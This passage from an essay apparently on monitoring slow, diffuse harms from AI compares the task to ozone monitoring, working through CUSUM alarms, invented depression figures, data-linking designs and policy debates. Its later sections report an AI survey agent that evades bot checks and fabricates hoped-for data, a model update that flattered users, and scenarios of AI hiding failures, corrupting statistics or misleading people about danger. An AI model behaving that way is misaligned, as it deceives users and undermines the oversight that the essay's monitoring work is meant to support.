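For a harm that takes many years to develop, the best option is probably a cohort study, which recruits people early and follows them. Researchers would record AI use and health at regular intervals to see which changed first. If someone's mood was already falling before they began to confide in a chatbot, the chatbot didn't start the decline. A longer study also needs fewer people, as long as the effect is present throughout. Following 63,000 people in each group for five years gives the same 315,000 person-years per group as the one-year comparison. But people in a cohort choose how much they use AI, so heavy and light users also differ in other ways, and those who become ill may be the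 most likely to drop out.

### Adding up small excesses

A monitor also needs a rule for when to react. Judging each month separately can fail, because a small rise may never produce one alarming month. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the excesses together:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

- $x_t$ is the number of cases this month, and $\mu$ is the number expected from the baseline.
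- $k$ is an allowance, usually half the rise that the monitor wants to detect. Subtracting it every month stops ordinary noise from building up.
- $S_t$ is the running total, which cannot fall below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when it passes a chosen threshold.

In an invented example, a health system with 600,000 patients expects 1,000 new cases of depression a month, and chance typically moves the count by about 30. To detect a rise of 30 cases a month, or 3%, the monitor uses an allowance of 15 and a threshold of 120. The true rate is 3% higher from month 5 onward.

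| Month | Cases | Excess minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,009 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 976 | −39 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,027 | +12 | 12 |
| 4 | 994 | −21 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,042 | +27 | 27 |
| 6 | 1,018 | +3 | 30 |
| 7 | 1,051 | +36 | 66 |
| 8 | 1,006 | −9 | 57 |
| 9 | 1,045 | +30 | 87 |
| 10 | 1,027 | +12 | 99 |
| 11 | 1,054 | +39 | 138 |

No month reaches 1,060, which is two standard deviations above the expected number, so an analyst checking months one at a time would have seen nothing unusual. The running total passes 120 in month 11, the seventh month of the rise.

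The chart shows a rise but not its cause, and depression rates drift for many reasons. It is therefore better to add up the difference between users and a comparison group, or between regions that got a feature early and those that got it late. The example also assumes that each month's noise is unrelated to the next month's. If high months tend to follow high months, as in the ozone record, the monitor needs a higher threshold.

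### Two hundred indicators

Nobody knows in advance which harm to look for, so a monitor would have to follow many outcomes in many groups. Tracking ten illnesses in 20 groups would produce 200 indicators. Even if AI had no effect on any of them, testing each one at the 5% level would flag about ten by chance. A real harm would therefore appear among mostly false alarms. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a monitor's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed harms keep growing.

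One remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 200, so that the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. A result then has to be at least 3.66 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The comparison that needed 315,000 people in each group would need about 810,000, and the national trend that took about nine years to detect would take about 12.

Another option is to keep the 5% level for a first look and test whatever it flags on the following year's data, much as NASA's team waited for another Antarctic spring. On average, only 0.5 of the ten false alarms would survive. But confirmation would take an extra year, and if each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real harm, both together would have only a 64% chance. Analysts who can tolerate some wrong leads may prefer to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, say to one in five, which reduces sensitivity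 less.

With CUSUM, the threshold controls the trade-off. The next table shows the results of a standard approximation for 200 charts like the one above, again assuming that the months are unrelated.

| Threshold | False alarms across 200 charts | Average wait to detect a 3% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | About 7 a year | 8 months |
| 150 | 2 or 3 a year | 10 months |
| 180 | About 1 a year | 12 months |
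| 240 | About 1 every 8 years | 16 months |

Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the wait but cuts false alarms more than fiftyfold. The right threshold depends on how people respond to an alarm. Seven false alarms a year are easy to tolerate if the first response is to spend a few days checking whether doctors have changed how they diagnose, but one a year may be too many if the first response is a public warning.

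### How the ozone network caught an unreported source

Atmospheric scientists have used a mature monitoring network to detect signs of unreported CFC production. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and they had reported almost none since 2006. Yet *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) concluded that somebody was probably still making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam. Its concentration in the air had fallen by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4% a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

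All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the slowdown, which made an instrument fault unlikely. But CFC-11 breaks down mainly in the stratosphere, so a change in air flow into and out of it could have slowed the decline even without new emissions. Montzka and colleagues found that the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%. In their simulations, it grew only when emissions rose. After 2012, autumn air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii that was high in CFC-11 also began to be high in other industrial gases, and winds had carried that air from eastern Asia.

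Using a simple model, the researchers estimated the increase in emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, on top of about 54,000. The more detailed simulations suggested that changes in air movement might account for up to half of it. For old foam to explain the emissions, it would have had to leak twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier. The researchers thought this improbable, which left unreported production as the remaining explanation.

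Finding the source required stations much closer to it. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to estimate that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reported that the region's emissions had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below their level before 2013.

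This was a success, but publication came about five years after the increase began. There was also an earlier sign of trouble. Scientists had expected the decline to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002, as less CFC-11 remained in old foam. It didn't, and scientists still hadn't explained why when the new emissions began.

The network also has large gaps. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says a station should ideally be within about 1,000 to 2,000 km of the emissions it is meant to detect. *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky*, by the environmental group NRDC, quotes a 2020 report that found coverage largely absent from all of South America, most of Africa and much of Asia. The rest of the CFC-11 increase could have come from a region no station covered.

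Governments have been slow to fill these gaps. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) lists ten suitable locations, five of them priorities. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have expressed interest, and a fund for pilot projects opened only in June 2026. To keep initial costs low, staff at each site would fill flasks with air twice a week for about six months before anyone paid for permanent instruments.

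*Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) reports that measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, were about 14,200 tonnes in 2023, when known sources should have produced at most 3,700.

Scientists detected unexpected CFC-11 emissions through air measurements, without relying on anyone to report them. Health records could similarly reveal unreported harms from AI, but national totals would only show that something had changed. To connect the change to a product, analysts would need to know where, when and how much people used it. Small surveys could show where a full cohort study would be worth the money.

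### Who would run it, and with what access?

Stein and colleagues want governments to lead in connecting three kinds of information: which businesses build on a model, how people use the resulting products, and the effects of that use. They suggest asking companies for usage by region, sector and purpose. Regional figures would let analysts compare local AI use with local jobs or health. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives combined data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary sharing is easier to start, but the companies that volunteer may not be typical.

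Paying for this monitoring is hard because the benefits are spread over everyone and the costs fall on a few. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, live indicators turn into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Even ozone monitoring partly depends on a voluntary trust fund, and Dulguerov and colleagues report that a regional calibration centre in Japan has closed. AI companies could fund the monitoring, but Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality. A levy on the companies, paid to a statistics office or health agency, would at least keep them from choosing the studies.

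Government AI institutes have the technical skill to interpret usage data. Those in the UK and the US have made voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release, and Stein and colleagues propose extending these agreements to cover data from after release. NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies, which observe AI in real use. But these institutes don't hold medical records, so they would have to work with a health agency.

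Outside researchers may soon have a legal route to some of the data in Europe. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets them request data from very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the new duties apply from January 2027. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include effects on mental well-being. A wider group can request data that is already public, but this is of little use for studying private chats.

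It is not yet clear how much of the chatbot itself this right covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations involve no web search. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Article 40 covers only designated services (European Commission, 2025), so the right does not apply to chatbots without a designation.

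The process has been slow for other services. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that almost 50 requests for internal data had come in by May 2026, seven months after the system opened, but no researcher had yet received any data. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day, 28 October 2025, and learned in February that it had failed five of seven criteria, including proof that it was independent of commercial interests, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). By September, Vermeulen and Lemoine write, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Even a successful request would provide only the company's half of the evidence, because Article 40 doesn't give access to medical records.

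With data donation, researchers don't need a company's permission because users agree to share their own records, as in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. People who volunteer may differ from everyone else, so it would be better to invite a random sample of the population and ask for a log of when they used AI rather than what they wrote. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that companies build tools for giving this kind of consent.

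### The privacy objection

A system that linked people's chatbot conversations to their medical records could do serious damage. A leak might reveal someone's illness to an employer, and a government could use the system to watch its critics. People who feared either might stop asking for help.

But a search for diffuse harm needs much less information than that. In the depression example, analysts need to know roughly how much each person used AI in each month and whether a doctor later diagnosed depression. They don't need a word of any conversation. The linking could work like this:

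1. People in a study give their consent, and the AI company sends a statistics office only a monthly band of use, such as "under one hour a week".
2. The health service sends the same office the dates of any depression diagnoses.
3. The office matches the two and replaces names with random codes. The company never receives medical data, and the health service never receives usage data.
4. Researchers work inside the office's secure system and take out only totals for large groups.

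Minimum group sizes, which can hide rare misuse in Clio, would hide little here because each group would contain thousands of cases. Consent is a bigger problem. If heavy users with depression refused consent more often than others, the harm would look smaller than it was. The health service could check for part of this bias by comparing the overall depression rates of those who agreed and those who refused.

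A country that rejected linking individuals' records could still compare regions. This would expose nobody's records, but the evidence would be weaker because regions with heavy AI use differ from others in many ways. Some questions, such as what a chatbot told people who later became ill, do require access to conversations. Researchers could wait to request those conversations until there was an alarm to investigate.

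### The design applied to 20 cases in 1,000

Suppose again that regular AI use raises the yearly rate of depression from 20 to 21 in 1,000, and that the increase builds up evenly over five years. A statistics office follows 1 million regular users and 1 million people who rarely use AI. Chance would typically move the difference between their rates by about 0.2 per 1,000 in a year. The office uses several years of records from before AI to measure how far the groups already differed. If the users' rate was 1 per 1,000 higher every year because more of them live alone, the office subtracts that 1 from the difference it finds later.

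The office then runs a yearly CUSUM on what is left, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, both in units of chance variation. The table shows the expected values, ignoring the small uncertainty in the baseline.

| Year | Extra cases per 1,000 users | In units of chance variation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 8.0 |
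| 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 12.5 |

The alarm would come at about the end of the third year. With 200 such charts, the office could expect a false alarm roughly every 20 months, so the named official would first check for other causes. The questionnaires that people fill in themselves should help show whether doctors had begun to ask chatbot users about their mood more often. The company would have to supply its release dates so that the official could check whether a new model came out just before the rise.

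Even if the monitoring system worked as planned and the fourth year's data confirmed the rise, about 200,000 of the 100 million regular users would already have had an extra episode of depression. National totals alone would have taken far longer to show it.

Breaking the results down by age could allow the harm to be detected a year earlier. If all the harm fell on teenagers and they made up a tenth of users, their rate would have to rise by 10 per 1,000 to produce the same total. With 100,000 teenagers in each group, the excess in the first year would be about three times the chance variation, and the running total would pass the threshold in the second year.

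Neither alarm would prove that AI was responsible, because heavy users may have become more isolated for other reasons in the same years. The agency could test this by asking the company to give a random group of users a version that discourages long sessions. If the group's depression rate then fell below that of other users, long sessions were probably part of the cause.

A delay between use and illness would be harder to overcome. If depression followed three years after use, the first alarm would come in year six instead of year three. Even if everyone stopped using the product that day, another 280,000 cases would appear from the previous three years of use.

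## What makes AI harder to monitor than the ozone layer?

The statistics office in the last example had one big advantage because doctors already diagnose depression and nearly everyone wants less of it. Ozone scientists had the same advantage throughout. Every station and satellite measured the same quantity in the same unit. Scientists argued for years about whether the instruments were accurate, but they agreed on what a lower number meant.

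They also had a theory that told them what else to measure. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who raised the alarm in 1974, proposed that CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

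The chlorine atom survives and can react again, so a little chlorine destroys a lot of ozone. The air over Antarctica contains few free oxygen atoms, so the second step is different there, but the chlorine still passes through chlorine monoxide (ClO), which instruments can detect. In 1987, scientists on NASA's flights into the ozone hole found that ozone dropped sharply where ClO rose. The theory hadn't made detection quick, because people following it had looked in the wrong place, 40 km up, but it gave them a way to confirm the cause. When a person becomes depressed after months of heavy chatbot use, there is no comparable trace to show whether the chatbot was the cause.

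AI might affect sleep, skill, jobs, friendships and politics, so a monitor has to follow many indicators and accept more false alarms. People also disagree about which changes would be harms. Many would call it a loss if people left more and more decisions to AI, but Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to AI with good values could be a serious mistake. Even an exact measure of the share of decisions left to AI wouldn't settle this disagreement.

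AI's benefits to some users can also offset its harms to others in an overall rate. Suppose a chatbot lowers the yearly rate of depression from 20 to 19 in 1,000 for 90% of its users and raises it from 20 to 29 in 1,000 for the other 10%. The overall rate stays at 20. CFCs had large benefits too, but those benefits didn't add ozone, so they couldn't mask the loss in measurements of the ozone layer.

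AI systems also change faster than anyone can study them. CFC-11 molecules made in 1974 and 1986 were identical, and each lasts about 50 years. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports an experiment on chatbot use run in July and August 2025. Every major AI company released new models before Xu and Malkin had finished their analysis. A study that took nine years to find a trend would cover dozens of models, and the companies could truthfully respond to its findings by saying they had withdrawn most of those models.

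AI is easier to study than the ozone layer in one respect, because an AI company can withhold a feature from a random half of its users. No such experiment was possible with CFCs in the atmosphere.

### AI can change the instruments

AI can change several of the instruments that would measure its effects, and the best-studied case is the online survey. By contrast, the chlorine that destroyed ozone had no effect on the Dobson spectrophotometers used to measure ozone.

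In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys under a consistent invented identity. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), its answers got past nearly every existing check. Adding 10 to 52 such answers, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted result in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election. The agent could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and produce matching data. In his abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

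Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he tested only whether an agent can complete a survey once somebody has given it the link. It is much harder for an agent to join a survey company's panel and stay there, because the better companies track each member's devices and behaviour across many surveys. Both are different again from a person who asks a chatbot for help with a question. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, but the distinction is sound, and later tests have looked at different kinds of AI use:

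| Test | What the researchers counted | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Participants whose written answers seemed to come from AI | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
| Prolific's test | Surveys that a program seemed to have completed | Under 1% at 12 companies, about 16% on Mechanical Turk |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT visibly helped a person | 1% on Prolific |

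Prolific built the detector and paid for the test in the second row. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector sorted all 249 test surveys correctly, but Westwood points out that outsiders cannot examine it. The suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk were much worse than a modern chatbot's, so they probably came from the simple scripts that have been a problem in online surveys for decades.

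The best evidence on AI use in online research comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers persuaded 408 weekly ChatGPT users to share their chat histories and their records from Prolific, an online research platform, and looked for chats that took place during a survey. Among 712,930 submissions, the share with AI help showed no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Five percent of the workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. The participants were volunteers, and about three-quarters also used other AI services, but the researchers could not see that use.

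AI has so far spoiled few answers on a well-run platform, but the platform would be slow to notice if that changed. Researchers approved 99.6% of the affected submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions that clearly banned AI.

Even a little contamination matters when the effect under study is small, because the spoiled answers come disproportionately from people who use AI a lot. Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of AI help roughly doubled with each standard deviation of extra daily ChatGPT use. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI has no effect on depression, and that a survey compares heavy users with people who never touch it. A chatbot writes 2% of the heavy users' answers, and its answers report depression 7% of the time instead of 2%. The survey would put the heavy users' rate at

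0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 7% = 2.1%,

which is the same as the harm in the depression example. If the harm were real and the chatbot always denied being depressed, the survey would hide about two-fifths of it. A new model that answered differently would add a step to the record.

Screening out bogus survey respondents can make the results less accurate. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of removing such respondents, human or not, from a survey of 11,114 US adults. One of them, matching people to a list of registered voters, increased the error because it threw out genuine answers. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) suggests recruiting widely for a first study and then inviting back only those who answered well. That should improve the answers, but people who answer carefully may differ from everyone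 else in how they use AI.

Some researchers have replaced survey respondents with AI models that play different kinds of people. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that these models exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. A more basic problem for monitoring is that simulated people cannot become lonely or lose their jobs.

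Written text has a similar problem. Text written since ChatGPT's release mixes human and AI writing, unlike the earlier abstracts that Kobak and colleagues used as a baseline. Xu and Malkin cite research showing that people have become more likely to use words that chatbots favour, so even text written without AI has changed. A researcher who tracked loneliness through the wording of forum posts could not easily separate a change in mood from a change in style. Subjects that people began to write about only after 2022 have no AI-free baseline at all.

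People's own accounts of AI are unreliable too. When Sehgal and colleagues asked Prolific workers directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. The figure was 14% with a method that hides individual answers. Yet among the weekly ChatGPT users whose histories the team examined, 68% had used it to help with a study. If the same rate held for the 63% of surveyed workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, about 43% of all those surveyed would have done so. The two groups may differ, and some people may not count one quick question as help, but the gap is large enough to make self-reported use a poor measure of exposure. User satisfaction is also an unreliable sign of safety, since Sharma and colleagues found that people rated potentially harmful conversations more favourably than average.

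Payrolls and death certificates are much safer from this. Medical records fall in between, because software that drafts notes for doctors could change how often doctors record a given diagnosis.

### When every measured number improves

So far the distortions have been accidental. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, described how they could become systematic. He starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A company can test thousands of ways to persuade someone to vote for a candidate because it soon learns which ones work, but it cannot use trial and error in the same way to help that person decide whether the candidate deserves their vote.

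Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. People will respond by choosing measurable substitutes for what they want, such as fewer complaints to the police as a substitute for safety. A system that optimised hard enough for fewer complaints could hide failures and discourage people from complaining. Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and correct the measures, but as the systems grow more complicated, this work will pass to AI that also pursues some measurable goal. People will in fact get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when most of them agree that something has gone wrong.

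OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users, which had scored well on user approval, was a small example of this mechanism. People noticed the problem within days, as Christiano predicts for the early period. Nothing so far shows that the later period he describes will follow.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear does not fit what economists know about agents, meaning anyone paid to act for somebody else. Agents often know things their employers don't, and they can use this to earn more or to do less of what the employer wants. Economists have studied these losses at length, and people still hire lawyers and fund managers who know far more than they do. But economists' models seldom include an agent more intelligent than its employer, so they may be of little use in the case that worries Christiano.

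Some outcomes are also hard to fake. An AI system might persuade a patient that they feel well, but it cannot easily keep their death out of the mortality statistics. To hide a decline in health in Christiano's scenario, AI would also have to corrupt those statistics or the people who interpret them. A loss of people's influence over how society is run is easier to hide, because no office keeps statistics on it.

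### Losing influence a little at a time

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts with older accounts in which AI seizes control suddenly. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI did most of this instead, those institutions could keep growing while responding less to what people want. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or suddenly becoming more capable. Losing influence in one area could also weaken people in others. For example, workers who no longer earned much could lose their influence over politicians. In the worst case, people would not be able to regain the influence they had lost.

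Economic output could rise throughout, so the usual indicators would look healthy. The authors call for ways to estimate how far the process has gone. A monitor might track workers' share of national income, or how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation, but there is no agreed level of either that would show people have lost control.

Davidson makes the fullest case against this. He argues that even if human labour became worthless, people would still own the companies and the machines, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. As long as people had the money, producers of culture would have to please them. He also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers warned them it was happening. He therefore expects this process to leave power with a few people. If AI reliably does what its users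 intend, he guesses that everyone losing control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

*Why do we need social singularity?* adds that these gradual accounts rest on the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. That assumption looks less doubtful than it did two years ago, though a law or a public backlash could still interrupt progress.

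Davidson's last point is that because the risk is gradual, people will understand it much better once it starts, and can respond then, with help from powerful AI. This is right only if somebody can see it starting. Ozone loss was also gradual, and much simpler, yet it went unrecognised for years. Davidson himself describes a scenario in which the warning fails because people in a competitive market come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and dismiss careful studies showing that those systems mislead them. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. It would also defeat the monitoring design in the last section, which assumes that an official who receives an alarm will act on it.

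### Social media is a closer precedent

Researchers have spent more than a decade on a question much like the one about chatbots and depression. Teenagers' mental health began to worsen in several countries in the early 2010s, around the time smartphones and social media became part of their daily lives. Researchers still disagree about the cause, even though huge surveys covered the period.

Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed three surveys covering 355,358 teenagers in the United States and the United Kingdom. An analyst of such data has to choose which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use, and what to adjust for, so they ran thousands of combinations of these choices. Technology use was associated with slightly lower well-being and explained at most 0.4% of the variation in it. Wearing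 glasses had a larger negative association with well-being. Orben and Przybylski concluded that effects this small did not justify a change in policy.

A share of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, since the share explained is the square of the correlation. The size of a correlation reveals little about how many people are harmed, as the depression example shows. If half the population used AI and their yearly rate of depression was 21 in 1,000 instead of 20, the correlation between AI use and depression would be only about 0.0035, roughly one-eighteenth of what Orben and Przybylski found. Among 100 million users, that would still mean 100,000 extra cases a year. But almost any difference between two groups can produce a correlation of 0.0035, or even 0.06, without one thing causing the other.

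The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks the 2019 analysis missed the harm because its average combined social media with television and computer games, and girls with boys. When Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) looked only at girls and social media, they found associations several times larger. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that childhood spent on phones caused much of the decline. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book in *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers had searched for large effects and found only small or mixed ones, or none. She wrote that studies following teenagers over time suggested that young people who already had problems used social media more, or used it differently.

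Both readings remained plausible because exposure was poorly measured. Parry and colleagues (2021) compared people's reports of their phone and other media use with device logs and found a correlation of only about 0.38. If the errors in those reports are random, they multiply any true correlation by about 0.38, so an observed correlation of 0.06 could reflect a true one of about 0.16. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their use, the errors could instead create an association where none exists. The recording of outcomes also changed. Corredor-Waldron and Currie attributed much of the rise in young people's suicide-related hospital visits in New Jersey to wider screening for depression and a new system of medical codes. These changes produced steps in the record like the ones that troubled ozone scientists, but they cannot explain the rise in suicides themselves among young Americans.

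Experiments helped, but less than either side had hoped. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 US adults to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, most of them for one week and the rest for six. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. This is good evidence that the platforms made people feel slightly worse, but it covers only adults over a few weeks. Haidt would also not expect it to show the full harm. He argues that a teenager who quits social media alone loses touch with friends who are still on it, whereas a whole school that quit might regain its old social life, and an experiment on scattered individuals cannot test that. Facebook's staggered rollout at US colleges came closer to testing it, since the site reached whole campuses at once. Students' mental health did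 get worse, but they were not children, and they were using the Facebook of the mid-2000s.

By the end of 2023, two official bodies had read much the same research and reached different conclusions. The US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet call social media safe enough for children. A committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Both statements can be true, and the remaining disagreement was over who should have to prove what, which more data could not resolve.

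Company logs could solve the problem of measuring exposure to chatbots, but the other difficulties are likely to recur. For example, a student who stops using AI may fall behind classmates who continue, so an experiment on individuals would again mix the effect of the product with the disadvantage of being the only one without it.

### Acting before, after or without proof

If evidence about slow harms arrives late or stays disputed, governments have to choose what to do in the meantime. One option is to restrict a product as a precaution, before anyone has proved that it does harm. Governments did this to protect the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while the flights that would confirm the cause of the loss were still under way. Australia has since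 taken the same approach to social media, barring children under 16 from holding accounts from December 2025.

Whether precaution is right depends on how likely the suspected harm is and how much harm the restriction itself would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restricting a chatbot would prevent 100,000 cases of depression a year if the suspected harm is real, but would certainly leave 20,000 people a year without help that now keeps them well. The restriction does more good than harm if the chance that the suspected harm is real exceeds 20,000 / 100,000, or 20%. A less harmful measure, such as a limit on late-night sessions for teenagers, would be justified at a much lower chance. The case for precaution is also stronger when damage lasts. CFCs stayed in the air for decades after people stopped releasing them, so every year of delay added to the eventual loss. Some effects of AI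 might fade soon after use stops, as Pedersen and colleagues suggested for doctors' loss of skill.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) avoids part of this calculation by arguing that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them slowly or create new ones. This works for measures that would be useful in all three cases, but not for measures such as a tax on automation, which would be a mistake in at least one of them.

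Others would wait for evidence before imposing strict rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that governments should begin with transparency laws like those in California and New York, then use what they learn to write stronger rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that by his own estimate powerful AI was only a year or two away, which left too little time to work in stages. Amodei has since called for much more than transparency laws. The dispute was about AI escaping human control, but waiting has another problem when harms are slow, because those laws would produce no evidence about whether depression had become more common. Waiting is right only if somebody is collecting the evidence, the harm can be undone once it is found, and people have agreed beforehand what result would make them act. None of these conditions held for social media when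 it spread, and only the second might hold for chatbots now.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as transformative but expect its effects to arrive at the pace that people and organisations change. They put more weight on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, and call it the most neglected defence. Resilience is useful here because it doesn't require anyone to identify the cause of a harm. Better mental health care would help a depressed teenager whether the depression came from a chatbot, school or a divorce.

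Resilience is enough only if institutions adapt at least as fast as harm grows and general remedies work against that harm. It would not have been enough for ozone loss. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the US Secretary of the Interior, favoured hats, sunscreen and dark glasses over a treaty. These would not have protected crops or stopped the loss from growing. Resilience might not be enough for gradual disempowerment either, because the institutions that are supposed to adapt would themselves be slipping out of people's control. It is better suited to loss of skill among doctors. A hospital could have its doctors do some colonoscopies each month without AI, which would cost little and keep them in practice even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong.
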